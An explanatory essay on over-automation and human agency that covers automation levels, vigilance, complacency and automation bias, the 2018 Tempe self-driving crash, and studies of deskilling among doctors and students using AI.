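# Over-automation, the loss of human agency, and the risks of regulating too much or too little

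## What over-automation means, and what can be lost

Automation means that a machine or program does a task, or makes a decision, that a person used to do. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design standards from the US aviation regulator, gives nearly the same definition. Automation often makes work faster, cheaper and safer, but it also has side effects. People stop watching, fall out of practice, get bored, or find that they can no longer change what the machine does. Specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have described these effects since at least the 1970s. Over-automation is automation carried so far that its drawbacks, including these side effects, outweigh its benefits.

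### One driver, three cars

Take a driver with a forty-minute commute, half of it motorway and half of it town streets.

In a manual car, the driver steers, brakes and looks around, and she learns a good deal by doing so. She knows the road is greasy this morning because the back of the car slid a little at the roundabout. She has noticed the van ahead drift twice, so she has left it more room. Many drivers enjoy driving on an empty road in spring, though nobody enjoys queuing at a junction.

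Her second car has driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while she supervises. On the motorway she may be able to take her hands off the wheel. In *Hands-free assisted driving megatest*, McNamara (2026) tested seven cars with this kind of technology on a 37-mile route for the British magazine Auto Express. Her job is now mostly watching, but according to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". She knows less than she did in the manual car, because she has seen the van but has not had to adjust to it. She also finds the queue less tiring and the empty road duller.

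The third car is driverless, and she reads in the back. She doesn't need to know anything about the road. SAE (2022), the engineering association that defines the levels of driving automation, lists a local driverless taxi as an example in its chart and says it may have no pedals or steering wheel. She has gained forty minutes a day but lost a drive she sometimes liked. If her eyesight failed, only this one of the three cars could still take her to work.

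### Degrees of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A blind-spot warning gathers and analyses information, and leaves the decision and the steering to the driver. A satnav also picks a route, which the driver then follows or ignores. Driver assistance automates all four functions for steering and speed, but it misses some of what happens on the road, which the driver has to notice and handle.

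A well-known ten-step scale describes how far the deciding function is automated. At the bottom the computer offers no help, and at the top it acts on its own and disregards the person. The middle steps matter most in practice. At one of them the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at the next it carries the action out unless the person objects within a set time. An inattentive person now counts as having consented, though an engineer might regard the change as small. This is the sort of effect Parasuraman and colleagues have in mind when they write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

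SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the usual standard for classifying automation in cars. It defines six levels by who steers, controls speed, watches the road, and responds when something fails.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
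| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and requests help in good time | May stop watching, but must respond to the request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself | Rides as a passenger |
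| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical driver could manage | Rides as a passenger |

The commuter's second car is at Level 2 and her third at Level 4. The levels describe the role that the designer intends for the person. A driver who ignores the road at Level 2 still has the driver's role but is neglecting it, so the label "Level 2" is no evidence that anyone is watching. The levels also don't rank technical difficulty. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and that a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

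The usual summaries of the standard leave out that the system disengages immediately when the person requests it at Levels 1 to 3, but may delay at Levels 4 and 5.

### Attention, skill, enjoyment and control

A person who hands a task to a machine can lose awareness of what is happening (attention), the ability to do the task (skill), the satisfaction of doing it (enjoyment), or the power to decide how it is done and to reverse it (control). Control is the closest of these to human agency, which is a person's ability to make choices that matter, carry them out, and contest or reverse what others or machines decide.

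These losses often occur together, but one can occur without the others. In her first week with driver assistance, the commuter may daydream for ten miles without having lost any of her driving skill. Her son, who learned in that car, may watch the road closely but brake badly on ice because he has never had to do it. A retired rally driver in the back of a driverless taxi can be alert, highly skilled and happy, yet unable to choose the lane.

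Engineers most easily overlook the loss of enjoyment. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators could evidently still run the plant and choose how to run it, but the automatic mode took away work they wanted to do. Bainbridge connects the story to the role of skill in a worker's status, and describes monitoring without skill as one of the worst kinds of job, both very boring and very responsible. The FAA standard also lists job satisfaction and self-worth among what automation can affect.

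A loss from automation matters when someone still depends on what was lost or valued it for its own sake. Hardly anyone misses knowing how to start an engine with a crank handle. Nobody relies on the attention of a passenger in a driverless car, so she may as well sleep, but a driver who naps in a car that still needs her attention could kill a cyclist.

### When automation is too much

Let $B(a)$ be the benefit of automating a task to degree $a$, and $C(a)$ the total downside, including lost attention, skill, enjoyment and control. Over-automation begins where one more step of automation adds more to $C$ than to $B$. This definition sets no limit on $a$ itself. Airliners fly themselves for most of a flight, and Norman (1989) observes in *The "Problem" of Automation* that accident rates fell as automation was introduced, while the crew shrank from three to two. On those figures, even that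 much automation was worth having. A modest lane-keeping feature could be over-automation if it saved the driver little effort and she used the spare attention to look at her phone.

Automation's gains and losses are hard to weigh because minutes saved are easy to count, while a lost skill may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling, the loss of a skill to a machine that now does the work, "will be visible only in hindsight". The result also depends on whose losses are counted, since automated driving lets a commuter rest while a cyclist bears part of the risk. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economics paper, builds this problem into its definition by measuring over-automation as the gap between the rate of automation that competing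 firms arrive at and the rate a planner would choose for all of them. In that model, the gap remains even when the planner gives no extra weight to workers' income, and both workers and owners end up worse off.

A regulator has to make this comparison on behalf of everyone, and can err by doing too much or too little. Overregulation means rules whose drawbacks, including delayed or lost benefits, outweigh the harm they prevent. Insufficient vigilance means failing to detect or act on a harm the regulator could have prevented.

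It also matters how a person came to rely on the machine. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 review of how people work with automation, define "use" as voluntarily switching it on or off, and "misuse" as relying on it too much. A tired driver who turns on motorway assistance is exercising her agency, but a worker whose employer forbids the manual mode is not, nor is a traveller in a town where the only taxis are driverless. This is true even if the machine does better than they would. They may be better off on balance, but the loss of choice still counts against the automation.

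People can also go from choosing automation to having no alternative without anybody deciding on the change. Someone who chooses driving assistance every day for ten years may no longer dare to drive without it, even though the off switch still works. The FAA standard recommends that users be able to override automation, except when there is no time for them to decide. It also forbids systems that depend so heavily on automation that their users can no longer recover from an emergency by hand.

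### Bainbridge's argument

Designers can leave people with a job they can no longer do. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation of why this happens, writing mainly about industrial plants, with examples from cockpits. In her account, a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever he can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the awkward ones. In practice, the operator has to check that the machine is working and take over when it is not.

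Operators need skill to take over from a machine, and they developed that skill by doing the work the machine now does. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert operator who has spent years monitoring gradually becomes more like an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

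Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now, which no training course can teach. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who is only monitoring it and must suddenly act has had no time to do this. The commuter who looks up from a daydream on the motorway is in the same position, with perhaps two seconds to act.

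Bainbridge reports that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log is of limited help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the firm installed the computer because it weighs more information, faster, than a person can, even a fully alert operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

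The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge suspected that the systems were "riding on their skills". The next generation of supervisors would not have those skills. So the most successful systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the most spending on training.

This argument draws on other people's studies and does not estimate the size of these effects. It applies only where a person remains the fallback. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A Level 4 car does not rely on its passenger as the fallback, but the problem remains for the people who maintain and dispatch it. Bainbridge also reports evidence in automation's favour. In one study, people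 controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. The extension looks sound to the extent that users must catch the agent's mistakes. The problem may even be worse with agents, because someone who delegates a kind of work from the start has no earlier skill to rely on and may never learn enough to step in.

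Norman, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, blamed poor feedback, rather than "overautomation", for operators losing touch with their machines. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust without alerting the crew until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it. Norman argued that a first officer flying by hand would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the captain would have looked into it. He also cited a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation, in which a first officer failed to notice that his captain was incapacitated, partly because the captain seldom answered him anyway.

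Norman is right that the harm automation does depends on more than how much of it there is. Better feedback reduces the harm from the same amount of automation, so more automation is worth having. But feedback addresses only part of Bainbridge's argument. An autopilot that announced every correction would keep the crew informed but still give them no practice at flying.

The two agree most closely about machines that are only partly capable. Norman thought the automation of his day was at the worst level of capability, good enough to take over the normal work but not to handle every abnormality. He wanted it to be either simpler or smarter. In a later essay on cars, he called automation most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

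Much of the car industry is now heading for roughly that spot. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes carmakers turning to "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. According to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, BMW plans to stop offering its Level 3 system in the 7 Series, Mercedes is putting more emphasis on a system that needs constant supervision but works on more roads, and Stellantis has shelved its Level 3 project. The reasons are mostly commercial. Level 3 is expensive, works in few places, and exposes the maker to legal risk by shifting part of the responsibility for driving from the driver to the car. Driverless taxis are advancing at the same time, as Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* notes. Level 3 also has a weakness, since a driver who has been allowed to look away must take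 over again when the car signals. But she knows when she may look away, while in a Level 2+ car she has to watch the road the whole time, even on a stretch of motorway that the car handles just as well.

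## Why people stop paying attention to reliable machines

A driver who supervises a capable car on the motorway has to keep looking out for something that hardly ever happens. People do this badly, for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Attention fades over a long watch, whatever the person is watching. People also check a machine less once it has usually been right, which is called automation complacency. In automation bias, people follow a machine's advice, or overlook what it didn't flag, despite available evidence that it is wrong. And when a machine fails, someone who has only been monitoring it struggles to understand the situation and take over, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem.

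### Long watches

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people watching radar screens missed signals. In his "clock test", which Noyes describes in a short history of vigilance research, people watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and had to spot its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. They also took longer to react as the session went on.

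Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention is based on Mackworth's work, but it is rather stronger than his results support. Although his watchers got worse, they still caught most of what they had caught at the start.

Shorter spells, breaks and feedback all improved performance, as did amphetamines in the short term. Feedback is the hardest of these to give a driver supervising an automated car. If she fails to notice a hazard and the car deals with it, she never finds out that she missed it.

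### Automation complacency

The people in the clock test had no machine to rely on, but those in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) did. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

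After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people using one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Fatigue alone can't explain this difference. The participants seem to have moved their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it.

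This experiment compared steady machines with changeable ones, and some of the steady machines were poor, so it doesn't prove that better machines make people less attentive. People may have been lulled because the machine behaved the same way all the time. The evidence on rare failures comes from older research cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. In that research, people detected failures less well when the system seldom failed.

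*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the later studies and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Experience helps a little. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 flight hours noticed more automation failures than non-pilots, though both groups showed complacency.

This is a problem for driver assistance. A commuter with her hands off the wheel isn't required to do a second task, but her phone, a passenger and the day's worries all compete for her attention while the road looks fine.

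### Automation bias

Complacent people don't watch the machine they are supposed to monitor. Automation bias also covers people who have the right information in front of them and follow the machine anyway. Researchers distinguish omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from commission errors, where a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

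Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens, in simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors. The 55% error rate often quoted for pilots in this research counts only omissions, not prompts that pilots wrongly followed. In one simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in an interview that they wouldn't do this.

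Those studies had no comparison group flying without the automation. Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, includes one. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that signaled when and how to respond. It was right about 88 events, gave no signal for six, and was wrong about six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

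| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses on the six events the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong prompts followed, out of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Total correct out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score. It gained about eleven correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the events where it failed. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the six unannounced events, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59%.)

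Overall, the aided students scored 88.7, barely more than the 88 they would have scored by always following the aid without checking the gauges. They caught some of the machine's mistakes but made nearly as many of their own. If a person is kept in the system to make it safer than the machine alone, these students hardly did that, even with accurate gauges on the same screen.

The students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 82% of events and that about 82% of its prompts were right, when both figures were 94%. They knew it was fallible and relied on it anyway. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that a warning label about a system's limits won't do much by itself.

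In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Adding a second person to watch the display made no difference to commission or omission errors, and neither did printing the word "Verify" next to each prompt. Telling students that they *must* verify prompts had no reliable effect. Explaining automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. That makes sense, since people can be suspicious of a prompt they see, but have no such cue when the machine gives no prompt.

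Professional pride may do more than instructions to keep people attentive. In the cockpit study, telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the same concept to AI systems and links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. These examples show that the problem occurs, but not how often. AI output may be harder to check than the prompts given to Skitka's students, who could test them by glancing at a gauge. Checking an AI-written summary of a contract, for example, means reading the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

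### The out-of-the-loop problem

A monitor who notices that something is wrong still has to work out what is happening and what to do about it. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. The experimenters varied how much of the deciding the participants did themselves, and then the expert system failed.

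After the automation failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions and understood the situation less well. The loss was smaller for people who had kept more control beforehand. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People have to put information together to make a decision, but they can watch a decision being made without doing anything with the same information.

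So a driver has to think about what she sees as well as look at the road. An eye-tracking camera could show that the commuter had watched a van for two minutes, but not whether she had thought about where it might go next.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The system drove a mapped 11.2-mile loop by itself, and a test driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

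The test driver had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The company had given her a performance reward a few months earlier. It required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, but according to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward where she had put it. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car covers a third of a mile in that time.

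| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
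| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually | Had not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Took the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the test driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected the woman from about 350 feet away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road, a mistake that a person watching the road probably wouldn't have made. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its test drivers to expect them and the drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

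Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second pause because they worried that the car would brake hard for hazards that weren't there. The pause gave the system time to check its finding and the driver time to take over, but the system didn't alert the driver when the pause began. If full permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision once the pause ended, the system was designed to rely on the driver instead of braking that hard, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

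Uber had also removed several things that might have compensated for an inattentive driver:

- The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched both off while its system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
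- Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat to log events. Uber gave that job to the driver after installing a tablet that simplified it, which also let the company run more cars.
- A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash.

The NTSB named the test driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to address their complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash, but the test driver had about one second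 left when she looked up.

The test driver's behaviour seems to have been both misconduct and automation complacency. She put her phone in place before she set off and let a programme run, which looks more like misconduct than a lapse of attention. The NTSB acknowledges that she chose to be distracted, but also calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Few people would watch television while steering a car through a town by hand, but this car's good record made it feel possible. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent video checks caught 18 other test drivers breaking the phone rule, and the company dismissed nine of them. By the time of the crash, Uber had good reason to expect that some of its drivers weren't watching the road.

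The effect of removing the second employee is harder to judge. The NTSB treats the removal as the loss of a safety layer, but in Skitka's experiment a second person made no difference. However, Skitka's co-pilots had arithmetic problems to do, and none of the students was watching television. A colleague in the passenger seat might not have seen the woman any sooner, but would surely have noticed the phone.

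### How much of the gain inattention consumes

The Tempe crash shows that inattention can be fatal, but a more reliable machine may still be worth having even if people pay less attention to it. That depends on how much rarer its failures become compared with how much more likely people are to miss them.

Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 uses and its supervisor catches 70% of the failures. In a million uses it fails 100 times, and the supervisor misses 30 of those failures. An improved version fails once in 100,000 uses, but the supervisor has relaxed and now catches only 30%. In a million uses it fails 10 times, and the supervisor misses 7. The improved machine is still much safer, but because the supervisor pays less attention, missed failures fall by a factor of about 4.3 instead of 10.

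More generally, let $f$ be the failure rate and $m$ the share of failures that people miss, so that unhandled failures occur at the rate $f \times m$. An improvement from machine 1 to machine 2 makes things worse only if

$$\frac{m_2}{m_1} > \frac{f_1}{f_2}.$$

Unhandled failures increase only if the share of failures that people miss rises by a larger factor than the number of failures falls. That can't happen in the example above. People already missed 30% of failures, so that share could rise by a factor of 3.3 at most, while failures fell tenfold. Even if the supervisor missed every failure, only 10 per million uses would go unhandled, a third of the old number.

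A reversal is more likely where people used to be very good at catching failures. If they caught 99% from the old machine and catch 80% from the new one, unhandled failures rise from 1 to 2 per million uses, although the machine is ten times as reliable. The share of failures they miss grows twentyfold, though a drop from 99% to 80% might not alarm anybody. Similar increases do occur. Skitka's students missed 3% of the unannounced events without the aid and 41% with it, almost fourteen times as many, although that experiment compared an aid with no aid rather than a good aid with a better one. Small improvements can also cause a reversal. If the machine's failures halve while catches fall from 70% to 30%, unhandled failures rise from 30 to 35 per million uses.

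The formula treats all failures as equally harmful, which is doubtful because engineers may fix the easy ones first and leave the strange ones to the supervisor. It also counts failures per use, but a driver who trusts her car more may use the system more often. If she used the improved system five times as often, unhandled failures would rise from 30 to 35 in the time she previously took to use it a million times. Some of the extra uses would replace driving by hand, which also has failures, so this isn't necessarily a loss.

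### Is it sensible to look less?

Checking a reliable machine less often may be good judgement rather than complacency. Attention is limited, and someone who checks a very reliable machine as often as an unreliable one is wasting it. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that a missed failure doesn't prove a person was complacent, because even someone who checks at the ideal rate will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often people should have checked and show that they checked less often.

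It makes sense to check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. If a check takes time and effort $k$ and has a probability $f$ of preventing a loss $L$, it is worth making only when $f \times L > k$. When failures become ten times rarer, a check has to prevent a loss ten times as large to be worth the same effort. The laboratory results are partly consistent with this view. Participants in the 1993 experiment neglected monitoring only when they had other work to do, and in Skitka's experiment, students with the automated aid scored better overall than those without it.

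But some of the students' neglect doesn't look like a sensible way to save attention. Checking a prompt took only a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate. They also didn't visibly benefit from the attention they saved, since they did no better on the tracking task than the students without the aid.

Driving also differs from most work in that the evidence of a failure soon disappears. An editor who checks one page in twenty of a machine translation can check the rest later. In Tempe, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond to the hazard. A driver who glanced up for an instant every ten seconds, even if that rate seemed sensible, would catch a hazard like that in time in only 20% to 40% of cases.

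People also can't tell from their own experience how reliable a very reliable machine is. If a machine fails on average once in 10,000 uses, a person has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 uses. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance is about 99%. The two machines will feel the same to nearly everyone, even though one fails ten times as often. A supervisor who relaxes because nothing has gone wrong yet is relying on very little evidence, and may be right only because the engineers built the machine well.

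Finally, $L$ has to include other people's losses. Someone can reasonably decide how carefully to read an AI-drafted email to a friend, but a driver who rarely looks up also endangers people around the car, who have no say in that choice.

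## How skills fade, or never form

Lost skills take longer to recover than lost attention. A daydreaming driver can look up in an instant, but if she has forgotten how to brake on ice, she can't relearn it before the next bend. Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer practised. Researchers have since looked for such losses among pilots, accountants, doctors, programmers and schoolchildren, with mixed results.

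People can lose a skill they once had, which is called deskilling, or never acquire it because a machine does the work from which they would have learned it, which is called never-skilling. A commuter who hasn't driven by hand for ten years risks deskilling, while her son, who learned to drive in an automated car, risks never-skilling.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of research on AI and learning, writes $K_0$ for a person's unaided ability before a period of using a tool and $K_1$ for their unaided ability afterwards. Deskilling then means that $K_1 < K_0$. Never-skilling is harder to detect, because a learner can improve and still end up below the level $K^*$ that she would have reached without the tool:

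$$K_0 < K_1 < K^*.$$

The commuter's son gets better at driving every month, so his progress alone doesn't show what he has missed. That would take a comparison with a similar learner in an ordinary car. For this reason, the best evidence on never-skilling comes from randomised trials, while most evidence on deskilling comes from following experienced people over time.

The work people do with an automated tool is a poor guide to whether their skills are fading or failing to form. Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, what remains later and carries over to new problems. Practice that feels harder, because people have to recall things and find their own mistakes, often produces learning that lasts longer. An assistant that removes this effort can therefore improve people's work while they learn less.

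### Which skills last

Skills don't all fade at the same speed. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a 2014 study of pilots by Casner and colleagues found that automation had left hand-flying largely intact but had weakened the thinking that goes with it. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next.

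This result is better than Bainbridge's account of rusty operators would suggest. But a pilot who takes over from a failed autopilot needs thinking skills before handling skills. She could hold the aircraft level while heading for the wrong valley, and she would still pass a test of handling alone. The pilots' minds also wandered more with automation, so some of the weakness may have been inattention rather than lost skill.

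Routine knowledge can fade too. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, studied a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the software was withdrawn, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). The loss had gone unnoticed for years because the software was doing those tasks. This is a clear example of deskilling, and it happened with software that wasn't AI, but a study of one group can't show how common the problem is.

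### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

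Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using AI with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI assistance. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Inexperience probably doesn't explain it either, since the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for 28 years on average.

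But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study almost doubled. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for how long the doctors spent looking because they had no data on it. The clinics with the highest rates beforehand also saw the largest falls, as would be expected if those earlier rates had been high by chance.

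Critics of the study point out that doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. Margondai and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument would be weak on its own, because advanced adenomas are rare. The doctors found about six per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and a study of this size could have missed a drop of nearly half.

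Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had done for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. On this reading, the doctors had got used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. This is closer to complacency than to deskilling, and it should wear off once the AI is gone.

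Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested roughly this in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

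| Detection rate | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse. Given the confidence intervals, a lasting loss as large as the Polish drop also looks unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

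The Norwegian trial is less reassuring about never-skilling. The inexperienced doctors' third phase came about 17 months after their first, and no comparison group trained without AI over the same period. The doctors might have improved more without AI. However, an earlier study found that trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies, so they may have had little room to improve.

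*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy studies together give some reason to think that doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the days they work without it, but little reason to think that the loss is permanent.

### With the machine and without it

A large Swedish trial of breast screening measured how well radiologists detect cancer with AI support, not whether their own skills fade, so its good results don't contradict evidence that they do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists who had AI support with pairs of radiologists who didn't, in about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced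 no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference may be due to chance.

The trial assigned women to each kind of screening at random, so a change in the patients over time can't explain its result, though it might explain the Polish study's. The trial is strong evidence that AI support helps to find cancers, but it didn't measure how well the same radiologists would read scans if the AI were switched off after five years. The Polish study did examine how doctors perform without AI after a period of using it, but less reliably and over only three months.

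The Polish figures also raise a problem for trials in which the same doctors work both with and without AI. During the winter, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI appeared to help. But before they began using AI, they had found adenomas in 28.4%. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, such a trial compares the AI with a weakened version of ordinary care and exaggerates its benefit.

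### Learning with an assistant

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly give some learners an assistant and then test everyone without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. One group practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot that would give them answers, another used a version that gave hints but held back the solution, and a third practised without AI.

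KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the free chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, and pupils with the guided tutor solved 127% more. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The free-chatbot group scored 17% worse than the pupils who had practised without AI. The guided group scored about the same as those pupils, so its large advantage in practice produced no detectable gain in the exam. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have thought both tools helped pupils learn.

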